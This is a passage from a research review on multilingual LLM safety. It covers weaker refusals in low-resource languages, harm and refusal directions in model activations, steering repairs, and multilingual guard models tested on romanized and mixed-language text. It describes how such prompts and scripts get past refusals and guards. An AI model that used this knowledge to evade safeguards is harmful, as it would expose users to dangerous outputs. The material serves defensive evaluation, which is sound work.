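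Gaikwad's result is the most exposed to this problem because the judge was a guard model with only 1 billion parameters and nobody checked its verdicts in the other languages. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of the safe answers in those languages and none in English, that error alone would produce the whole result. Gaikwad acknowledges the missing check and notes that one of the highest rates is based on six Yoruba answers that no Yoruba speaker has verified. Translation seems to have mattered less, since keeping only prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points.

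### Safe because the model did not understand

A model that can't read Swahili can't help with a harmful request in Swahili. It may answer some other question or produce nonsense, as small models did with encoded text. Whether this makes the model look safe depends on how the study counts. Suppose it gives these answers to 100 harmful prompts in each of two languages:

| | English | Language L |
|---|---|---|
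| Refusals | 90 | 60 |
| Incoherent or irrelevant answers | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 10 |
| **Harmful share of all answers** | 10% | 10% |
| **Harmful share without the incoherent answers** | 10% | 14% |
| **Share of answers both safe and relevant** | 90% | 60% |

The languages are equally safe by the first measure, but L is somewhat worse by the second and much worse by the third. Gaikwad's test used the first measure. Zhang and colleagues used the second, which made little difference because only 0.7% of their responses were invalid. The joint evaluation required relevance, as the third measure does, so part of the lag that Vij and colleagues report could come from nonsensical responses rather than harmful ones. They saw more nonsense and made-up content in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the other languages.

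In the early studies, models already often failed to understand prompts in low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to almost all prompts in high-resource languages but to only about 80% in low-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and other reviews usually repeat the rates of harmful answers from that period, which don't show how often models misunderstood the prompt.

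Some recent studies directly measure whether models understand the prompts. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a comprehension rate, the share of prompts the model understood, alongside the rates of refusal and harm. If comprehension is low, the other rates are hard to interpret, since a model that understands the language poorly may refuse even harmless prompts.

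*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had models summarize in English the goal of each harmful request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals from English prompts but only 10.0% to 48.4% from prompts in four lower-resource languages. Larger models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in the same languages.

The four small models' average rate of harmful responses to harmful requests fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages. Their refusal rate stayed near 25%, while the share of responses that gave no coherent answer rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The models produced fewer harmful responses in these languages because they were less capable in them.

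Incomprehension is a good explanation for the results from small models, but a poor explanation for why Grok looked safer outside English. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs that Grok had failed to understand the prompt, and it found them in only 2.2% of responses. Correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one point, and English remained 6 to 9 points worse than the low-resource languages.

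The check can miss a partial misunderstanding, though. A model that recognizes only one alarming word may still produce a normal refusal. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, gives some reason to suspect this, because models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts. They did so in English as well, so poor comprehension can't be the only cause. Languages differed more clearly in how often harmless prompts led to irrelevant or incoherent answers, which were more common in African languages than in English. As with disguised text, a study needs harmless prompts to separate refusals based on understanding from lucky ones, and it should also ask the model to explain what each prompt means.

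## Why refusals weaken in some languages

At least three failures could lead a model to answer a harmful request in Khmer that it refuses in English. It may not understand the request, may understand it but not recognize that it is harmful, or may recognize the harm and still not refuse. Each failure needs a different repair, and refusal rates alone can't show which one occurred.

### Three failures and how to tell them apart

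Failure to understand is the easiest cause to detect, because it also worsens answers to harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa before tuning it for safety in that language. The model scored a perfect refusal rate, but a judge rated 96.2% of its responses as low quality, and it was unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. It often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

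This failure is rarer in more capable models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, small models often couldn't recover the goal of a request, but models with 27 billion or more parameters and commercial models usually could. Depending on the language, these models gave no coherent answer in 2.5% to 11.7% of cases and refused in 70.4% to 90.9%.

The other two failures can both produce a fluent harmful answer, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell them apart. If the model doesn't detect harm, it processes the request much as it would a request for a cocoa recipe. If it detects harm but doesn't refuse, its computation does distinguish the two requests, but the distinction has too little effect on the answer.

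### Measuring harm inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. In this research, saying that a model "represents" a request as harmful means only that harmful and harmless requests produce reliably different activations, so the activations carry information about harm.

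The usual way to find this information is to average the activations of many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. With μ_H and μ_N as the two averages, the harmfulness direction is

v = (μ_H − μ_N) ÷ ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference. The harmfulness score of a new request with activations h is the dot product s = h · v, which measures how far the request lies along that direction.

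Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6.2 along this direction and the harmless average 1.2. A new request at (4, 3) scores 4.8, which is closer to the harmful average.

Researchers often use the AUC to summarize how well such scores work. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

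A high AUC shows that harmful and harmless requests produce distinguishable activations, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations and observing the answers. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a direction computed from English prompts to Gemma 2 9B's activations as it processed harmful requests in Yoruba. The model then complied with 28% of the requests, down from 58%, so the direction influences refusal.

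Papers often compute a direction from harmful and harmless prompts but call it the "refusal direction". Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harm and refusal have separate directions, so a model can represent a prompt as harmful and still comply with it.

### Evidence that models register harm but don't refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that this is what usually happens. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

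On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3%, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. The models refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in those languages, so they still distinguished between harmful and harmless prompts.

The automated judge was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so the unrefused 56% were not all harmful answers. Some may be failures to understand the prompt.

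Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. The AUC was above 0.85 for most combinations of model and language, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource ones.

In the two-number example, suppose the model tends to refuse when the score exceeds 4. In English, the average harmful request scores 6.2, so the model refuses it. If all scores in another language are 3 points lower, the average is 3.2 for harmful requests and −1.8 for harmless ones. The two groups are as far apart as before, so the AUC is unchanged, but the average harmful request no longer exceeds 4. Lowering the threshold to 1 for that language would restore the refusals.

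The repair that Aziz and colleagues tested works on this principle. A small classifier uses the model's activations to label each prompt harmful or harmless. While the model answers, the system strengthens the harmfulness signal if the label is harmful and removes it otherwise. The classifier learns from high-resource languages, either alone or with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table shows the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

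| | Original model | Repair without target-language examples | Repair with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the 64 examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful prompts on average and 12.7% of harmless ones. This is good evidence that some refusals fail because the signal is too weak.

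The remaining failures had different causes in the two models. In Gemma, the classifier had labeled 93.7% of the harmful prompts that still got no refusal as harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labeled 67.8% of such prompts as harmful, but the stronger signal still didn't produce a refusal. In Amharic, the worst case, the classifier recognized 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but even with the stronger signal Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all the harmful prompts, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix.

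### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

An AUC depends on the harmless prompts as much as on the harmful ones. For the harmless prompts, Aziz and colleagues used ordinary instructions that differ from the harmful prompts in topic and style. A direction that separates the two sets might therefore reflect alarming vocabulary or typical phrasing rather than harm.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) trains a harm classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's activations in English and tests it on nine other languages. It runs the test once with easy harmless prompts and once with prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of innocent requests that contain alarming words.

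| Language | AUC with easy prompts | AUC with XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The easy prompts reproduce the optimistic result, but with XSTest the classifier was hardly better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. Models may therefore detect blatant harm in these languages but fail to distinguish "kill a process" from a real threat.

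Translation may explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English, and Telugu scored about as well as Vietnamese and Arabic, whose AUCs fell much less. But back-translation can hide the mistakes that matter for XSTest. If a program translates "kill a process" with a verb that applies only to living things, the phrase becomes alarming in Telugu but may still return to English as "kill a process". The study also covers only nine languages, and the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant after accounting for translation quality and the number of tokens each language needs per word.

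*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version that replaced only the harmful phrases. A classifier trained separately for each language had an AUC of at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource languages, even where models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the later layers.

This favors the view that models represent harm in languages such as Swahili, but in a form that a classifier trained on English may miss. However, replacing the harmful phrases also changes the vocabulary, so a classifier trained in the same language can learn the words typical of each set. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore weaker evidence than high accuracy on XSTest.

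### Evidence of a weak link to English

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to suit local usage. The main measurements cover Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

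For each language they subtracted the average activations of safe prompts from those of harmful ones, then measured how much of the corresponding English difference this recovered. With r_en as the English difference and r_L as the difference in language L, the retained share is

(r_en · r_L) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A result of 100% means harmful prompts in L move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't move the activations along it at all, and a negative result means they move them the opposite way.

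The retained share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with Swahili in Llama the exception at about 27%. For literal translations, it was negative in six combinations. Literal and localized prompts gave nearly the same direction within each language, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical directions. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to the safety mechanism learned in English.

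That inference is weak because the literal and localized directions both come from subtracting the same average of safe prompts from a set of harmful ones. If harmful prompts differ from safe ones mainly in style or source, the two directions will look alike whether or not the model encodes harmfulness.

The behavioral evidence provides only limited support. The models assigned an average probability of about 1% to a set of standard refusal phrases, but the paper gives no corresponding figure for English. The measure also misses refusals that use different wording. The average for Swahili was about 0.2%, yet Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen refused 22.9%. The prompts differed between the studies, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

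Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and make no causal claim. They didn't change the activations to see whether refusals returned, but they recommend such experiments. They also warn that Amharic words break into many tokens, which may distort the measurements before any safety mechanism acts.

### Whether the two studies conflict

A small retained share is compatible with a high AUC, because the retained share measures the size of a difference and the AUC measures how reliably it separates two groups. Suppose the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are 10 points apart in English but only 0.8 points apart in another language, a retained share of 8%. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the averages are d apart, then

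AUC = Φ(d ÷ (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With σ = 0.2, the AUC is 0.998, so someone could separate the groups almost perfectly. With σ = 1, it is only 0.71. Both cases have the same retained share.

Negative shares are harder to reconcile with AUCs above chance. They mean harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones, which puts the AUC below 0.5 under the same assumptions. Both studies tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Oppong and colleagues found negative shares in three of these four cases, while Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance in all four.

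The safe prompts are the most likely reason. Aziz and colleagues translated the same prompts into every language, so differences in topic and style stayed largely the same across languages. Oppong and colleagues took their safe prompts from one dataset for English, a collection of translated sentences for Twi, and general instruction datasets for the other languages. Subtracting these safe prompts mixes the difference between harmful and safe prompts with differences between the datasets, which could make directions diverge even if the model represented harm identically in every language.

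The choice of layer may matter too, because a measurement at one layer can miss a signal that is present at another. Oppong and colleagues based their main results on layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer in each model that most influenced refusals. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, the refusal direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, was almost at right angles to the English one at layer 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, but the two aligned better at layers 35 to 40.

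Aziz and colleagues probably overstate how well the models represent harm in low-resource languages, because their harmless prompts were too easy. Oppong and colleagues probably understate it, because their safe prompts weren't comparable. Both groups interpret their results as showing that models register harm without refusing, but neither study rules out that models fail to register subtler harm. Both also tested only open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so how much each failure contributes may differ in leading commercial models.

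### Shared refusal directions and safety neurons

Wang and colleagues found that languages share much of the safety mechanism, so developers may not have to build refusals separately for each one. Directions computed from English, German, Chinese or Thai prompts were roughly parallel, and changing the activations along any of them affected refusals in all 14 languages tested.

One proposed explanation for the remaining failures is that models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English. On a measure of how distinctly the two kinds of prompt cluster, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. It scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Cluster separation alone therefore can't explain in which languages refusals fail.

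The sharing is weaker in languages with less data. In the study that included Bashkir, Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little reliable effect on refusals in any language, including their own.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons that respond to harmful prompts in both English and another language. These make up less than 0.3% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the models tend to be safer in languages that share more of them with English. Disabling them raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers in the other languages from 22.1% to 34.0%, compared with 23.1% after disabling random neurons. In Llama, the rate rose from 35.1% to 40.7%, compared with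 36.5% for random neurons. The shared neurons clearly matter in Qwen, but they account for little of Llama's safety in this test.

Features related to safety can also overlap with those that identify the language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) reports this overlap in Llama and Qwen, most strongly in the late layers, but found the features largely separate in Gemma. Changing safety features could make a model reply less fluently or in a different language, so a repair that edits activations needs testing for these side effects.

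### What the safety data leave out

Models can't learn to recognize harms that their training data don't cover. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 21 safety resources for Hausa, Swahili and French. It assessed each language separately because a dataset's overall figures can mislead. A dataset advertised as having 14 languages and 20,000 examples may contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts for one of those languages, checked by a single person.

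Some material described as native-authored was machine-translated from English. Other datasets reused the same text, so the supply of data looked more varied than it was. Neither Hausa nor Swahili had any native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content. One project used the same translation process for both languages, and its Hausa policy texts fell below the project's quality threshold while the Swahili ones passed easily.

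The missing categories are a plausible reason that models fail to recognize harm, particularly when people describe self-harm in local expressions that no translated English prompt contains. The audit doesn't show that these gaps cause failed refusals, because it covers three languages and public resources, many of them built for evaluation, and companies may train on private data.

### Matching the repair to the failure

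| Failure | How to recognize it | Most direct repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the request | It can't summarize the request, and harmless requests fail too | More text in the language |
| It understands but doesn't register harm | It summarizes correctly, but its activations don't separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones | Safety examples in the language, including harmless lookalikes |
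| It registers harm but doesn't refuse | Its activations separate the two, but it answers anyway | A changed threshold, a stronger refusal signal or a monitor that reads activations |

Changing the threshold is the easiest repair, since a few dozen examples may be enough, but it works only if the scores separate harmful from harmless requests. Balani and Panda found an AUC of 0.56 for Amharic, so any threshold low enough to catch most harmful requests would also catch most of the harmless requests that resemble them.

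A monitor that reads activations can block a harmful request when the model registers the harm but strengthening that signal doesn't make it refuse. In the experiment by Aziz and colleagues, the repaired Qwen refused about 63% of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages. Also blocking every prompt that the classifier flagged would have raised the share stopped to 88%. For Llama the figure would have risen from 48% to 74%, and for Gemma it would have stayed near 91%. The false alarm rate is unknown, but the XSTest results suggest that it could be high.

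Adding training data is the slowest of the three fixes, but the only one that can supply missing knowledge. The quality of the data can matter more than the quantity. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Zhang and colleagues used translated harmful prompts paired with refusals to train only the neurons involved in safety in English. They changed less than 0.6% of the model's parameters and report better safety in other languages with little loss of general ability.

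Teaching a model a language can also make it less safe. A model that used to answer harmful Hausa prompts with nonsense may learn to answer them properly before it learns to refuse them. The same review cites evidence that training on harmless text in a new language can weaken existing safety behavior. Developers who add a language therefore need to add safety examples too, then measure refusals again.

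## Guard models for many languages and for mixed-language text

When a model refuses harmful requests less reliably in a language, a separate guard can still block them, but only if the guard works in that language. Developers have tried three designs. Some translate each message into English and pass it to an English guard. Others use a guard trained on safety examples translated into many languages. Still others use a guard trained on a few languages and rely on its underlying model's general knowledge of the rest.

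### How the three designs work and fail

Translating text into English first makes sense because English guards have the most training data, and a translation system has usually processed far more Hausa than any safety dataset contains. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that Bell and colleagues (2025) found this method better than multilingual classifiers at detecting toxic text in most low-resource languages. But if the translator softens an insult or renders slang literally, the guard receives a milder message than the user wrote. Language models can also refuse to translate harmful text, which is one reason *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate to prepare its training data.

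Developers who train a guard on translated data do the translation in advance, so the guard reads each user's message in its original language. They can inspect the translations, and a few bad ones among thousands have little effect on the guard. But the examples still describe the harms that English speakers wrote about. A translation can also change an example's meaning while the label stays the same. If "kill a process" becomes a sentence about killing a living thing and is still labeled safe, the guard learns to treat that sentence as safe.

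Transfer between languages relies on multilingual models' tendency to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, even when the languages differ. A guard that learns to separate safe from unsafe text in Hindi may therefore also work in Marathi, even if it was trained on no Marathi safety data. Transfer fails when the model knows little of the target language, and developers won't notice the failure without test data in that language.

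### Guards trained on translated examples

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, assembled 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 0.43 million came from real conversations with chatbots, and the other 1.47 million are versions of an English dataset called WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix training set has 86,759 examples, according to *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), and 17 versions of each make 1.47 million. The data therefore contain much less variety than the total suggests.

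Annotators checked 50 samples in each language and gave the translations an average score of 81 out of 100. Their majority safety verdicts almost always matched for the English text and its translation. But individual annotators often disagreed with each other, so some labels are doubtful in any language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which reuses the data for a newer guard, reports that 43% of the samples contain no model answer and so can't help train an output guard.

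PolyGuard's best version had an F1 score of 87.1 out of 100 on harmful requests in its own test set, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. It did worse outside English on other test sets, with F1 falling from 93.9 in English to 86.4 in the other languages on MultiJail, and from 72.1 to 35.3 on XSafety. The XSafety result is hard to interpret because Joshi and colleagues measured 64.5 for PolyGuard on the same benchmark. Kumar and colleagues had to add safety labels to XSafety themselves, so differences in labeling may explain much of the gap.

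Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to make translated data less specific to American culture. One language model picks out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrites them for the target culture. For example, a question about Thanksgiving dinner might become one about a Diwali meal. Google Translate then translates the text. The system translates it back into English and discards it if an English guard's verdict has changed. This filter misses errors that disappear when the text is translated back, as the mistranslation of "kill a process" could. The resulting dataset has 386,661 samples in nine languages.

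The cultural rewriting raised average F1 over eight test sets slightly, from 81.7 with plain translation to 82.8. GPT-4o rated the rewritten examples 3.74 out of 5. Joshi and colleagues found that the model sometimes returned the text unchanged or altered only superficial details. With synthetic jailbreak examples added, the final guard scored about 1% higher than PolyGuard on average.

PolyGuard and CultureGuard each score higher than the other on test data made by their own developers. On PolyGuard's prompts, PolyGuard scored 84.7 and CultureGuard, without the jailbreak examples, scored 78.9. On CultureGuard's responses, CultureGuard scored 85.6 and PolyGuard scored 80.4. A difference of 1% in an average that includes both sets is therefore weak evidence that either guard is better.

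The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's guards, which support 119 languages and dialects. Their training set has 1.19 million samples, nearly half of them in Chinese or English. Thirteen languages account for 94% of the data. If the remaining 67,000 samples were spread evenly over the other 106 languages, each would have about 630. The distribution is probably much less even, because the team translated its data into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the guards must depend on transfer from Qwen3, the multilingual model they are built on.

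The Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones that had the same sentence structure, to keep the guard from relying on wording. It also added a third label, "controversial", which an owner can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The largest guard has an average F1 of 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, but that average uses the better mode's score for each set. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. An owner who doesn't know which kind of prompt will arrive should expect the lower figure.

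### From 13 languages to 100

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) describes the most ambitious use of transfer. Bansal and Mishra translated MultiJail into 100 languages, ran the translations through the multilingual model XLM-R, and averaged the model's internal representations for each language. They then clustered the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They chose 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each group, and trained a small guard on safety examples translated into those languages.

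Transfer between languages worked well in the tests. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. Choosing the training languages carefully may matter less than the method implies. Training on Chinese instead of Hindi lowered F1 by only 3.6 points on six languages from the Hindi group, and training on Hindi instead of Chinese lowered it by 0.8 points on six from the Chinese group.

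The full guard's larger version averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages missing from its training data. But the non-English tests in this comparison and the non-English training data were all machine translations of English prompts. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of prompts written around local cultures, the same guard scored 56.8, compared with PolyGuard's 75.7. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of relying on machine translation.

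### Languages claimed and languages tested

| Guard | Languages claimed | Languages in the safety training data | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | 17 in its own test set |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 13 named, others 6% of the data | 10 named and 30 others for prompts |
| CultureGuard | More than 20 | 9 | 20 |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 24 in the main results |

A claim to support a language can mean only that the underlying model has processed text in it. Even a test in the language can reveal little if it consists mainly of harmful prompts, because F1 then rewards a guard for flagging everything. If a share *u* of the test prompts is unsafe, a guard that flags every prompt has

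F1 = 2u ÷ (1 + u)

A guard that flags every prompt gets an F1 score of about 67% when half the prompts are unsafe and 95% when nine tenths are. One of CREST's test sets comes from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. On this set, CREST's larger version scored 78.1 in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, and its smaller version scored 62.4 in Thai. If CREST was tested on both halves, flagging everything would have scored 66.7, so the smaller version did worse in Thai than a guard that blocks every message. This is hard to see from CREST's high averages because they include easier sets.

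### Southeast Asian and African tests

Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, tested guards in English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The prompts are not local, since all of them are English prompts put through Google Translate. The published detection rates and precision (the share of flagged prompts that are truly unsafe) are enough to calculate both error rates:

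| Guard | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard | 3% | About 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | About 1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69% | About 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 55% | About 46% |

The small Llama Guard flagged 45% of the unsafe prompts and 46% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing. The larger one missed 41% of the unsafe prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, so language explains only part of its poor result.

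SEALGuard's near-perfect score probably won't carry over to real traffic. Shan and colleagues trained it on 5% of the same dataset, about 1,480 English prompts and their translations. The safe prompts are ordinary instructions from one source and most of the unsafe ones come from another, so a guard can separate them partly by topic and style. Classifiers did the same with the easy harmless prompts in research on models' internal activations. The test shows that a little translated data can teach a multilingual model this distinction in ten languages, but the test includes few harmless prompts that look dangerous.

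*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions about local concerns, written by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate produced versions in ten African languages, and an automatic quality check removed the worst.

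The table gives F1 scores for five of the 15 models. Of the five, only the last two can apply rules supplied by the user.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
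| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard's scores are stable but low. If about half the conversations break the rules, flagging every conversation would score 67, higher than PolyGuard scored in any column. PolyGuard has its own fixed list of harms, so it may have failed mainly because the test used different rules. The drops in the other rows are better evidence of how language affects performance. DeepSeek-3.1, a general-purpose model not trained as a guard, lost 18 points when everything was in an African language but still scored highest.

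Keeping the rules in English often helped. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, with 120 billion parameters, scored 81.5 with English rules and 52.0 with translated ones. Poor translations may explain part of this drop, since a single native speaker checked 20 samples in each of four languages and nobody checked the other six. With everything translated, models misjudged 24% of the conversations in Swahili but 44% in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

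A smaller test measured how the policy's language alone affects a guard's judgments. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* describes a Mozilla experiment with 30 questions relevant to asylum seekers, in English and in human-checked Farsi translations. Three chatbots answered them, and three guards scored the 180 answers against the same policy in each language. When only the policy's language changed, a guard called Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 answers, and a guard based on GPT-5-nano reversed its pass-or-fail verdict on about 27. Glider ran only once, so some of its changes may be random.

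The third guard, FlowJudge, changed its score this much for only three answers, but it gave nearly every answer a high score. It rated one chatbot's Farsi answers 1.2 points higher than a Farsi-speaking researcher did, and the English answers 0.4 points higher. A guard with this bias would let more bad advice through in Farsi than in English. The right verdict also depends on who is asking. Telling a traveler to contact their embassy is normally good advice, but it can endanger someone fleeing persecution by their own government.

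### Romanized and mixed-language text

Many people mix languages or write a language in something other than its standard script. A Bangla (Bengali) speaker may type in Latin letters because it's easier on their keyboard, and use English words when writing about work or technology. Speakers in many African countries routinely switch languages within a conversation. These ordinary habits can reduce a guard's accuracy as much as deliberate disguise does.

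A script detector can't distinguish romanized Bangla, such as "ami cocoa khete chai" ("I want to drink cocoa"), from English because both use Latin letters. A system that sends each script to a different guard will therefore choose the wrong one. If the writer uses Bangla script but leaves "cocoa" in Latin letters, the sentence is ordinary but counts as mixed-script under Unicode's definition. Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, can combine English, Malay and romanized Chinese entirely in Latin script, so a script detector doesn't detect the mixing.

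Language identification has different problems. Most identifiers are classifiers that estimate a text's language from its words or short runs of letters. In the cocoa sentence, "ami" is also French for "friend", "chai" is also an English word for a kind of tea, and "cocoa" is English. Romanized Bangla has no single standard spelling, so another writer may type "aami" or "khaite". Developers can add a label for romanized Bangla and train on such text, but short messages with unusual spellings will still be difficult to identify. A mixed sentence also has no single correct label. If the system picks French, it may send the message to a translator that returns nonsense.

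A multilingual guard that reads every message directly does not need to choose a language, but it must still interpret the text correctly. Kumar and colleagues found that adding real conversations to translated training data made PolyGuard more robust, including on mixed-language text. In the hate-speech test by Sabadin and colleagues, however, PolyGuard still often missed hateful messages in romanized Hindi and often flagged non-hateful ones.

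On a benchmark of prompts that switch between languages, the two versions of CREST had F1 scores of 93.2 and 92.5, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. But the benchmark consists of attacks, so a guard that treated language mixing itself as suspicious would also score well, even if it blocked harmless messages from bilingual users.

### Six ways to write Bangla

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, did include harmless messages. Their benchmark has 2,366 prompts in six forms:

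- standard Bangla
- romanized Bangla
- "Banglish", here romanized Bangla with English nouns
- Bangla script with English nouns
- Bangla with misspellings
- regional dialect

BanglaVeilGuard is a lexical guard, since it decides from characters and words, and it needs very little computing power. It keeps the original prompt and adds several processed versions. One applies NFKC and removes invisible characters, another adds Bangla equivalents for common romanized words, a third marks where the script changes, and a fourth standardizes frequent misspellings. The guard counts short runs of characters and words in all the versions, and a simple statistical model uses the counts to estimate the probability that the prompt is unsafe, safe or "safe-sensitive", meaning harmless but on a delicate subject.

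It refuses a prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise it marks the prompt for review if no label has a probability above 0.55. In the tests, prompts marked for review didn't reach the main model either. The error rates therefore depend on whether they count as blocked:

| Guard | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard, refusals only | 11.5% | 20.0% |
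| BanglaVeilGuard, refusals and reviews | 6.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 44.8% | 13.3% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-SG-8B | 58.3% | 35.6% |

The second row comes from tests with TituLLM, a Bangla model that never refused a prompt without a guard. The guard caught far more unsafe prompts than the two larger guards, but a product that used it this way would block about two in five harmless messages.

Some of this withholding seems avoidable. Suppose the guard assigns a prompt a 10% probability of being unsafe, 50% of being safe and 40% of being safe-sensitive. The two harmless labels total 90%, but the guard withholds the prompt because neither label exceeds 55% on its own. Adding the two harmless probabilities before checking for uncertainty would let this prompt through.

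The next table breaks down the results with TituLLM by form:

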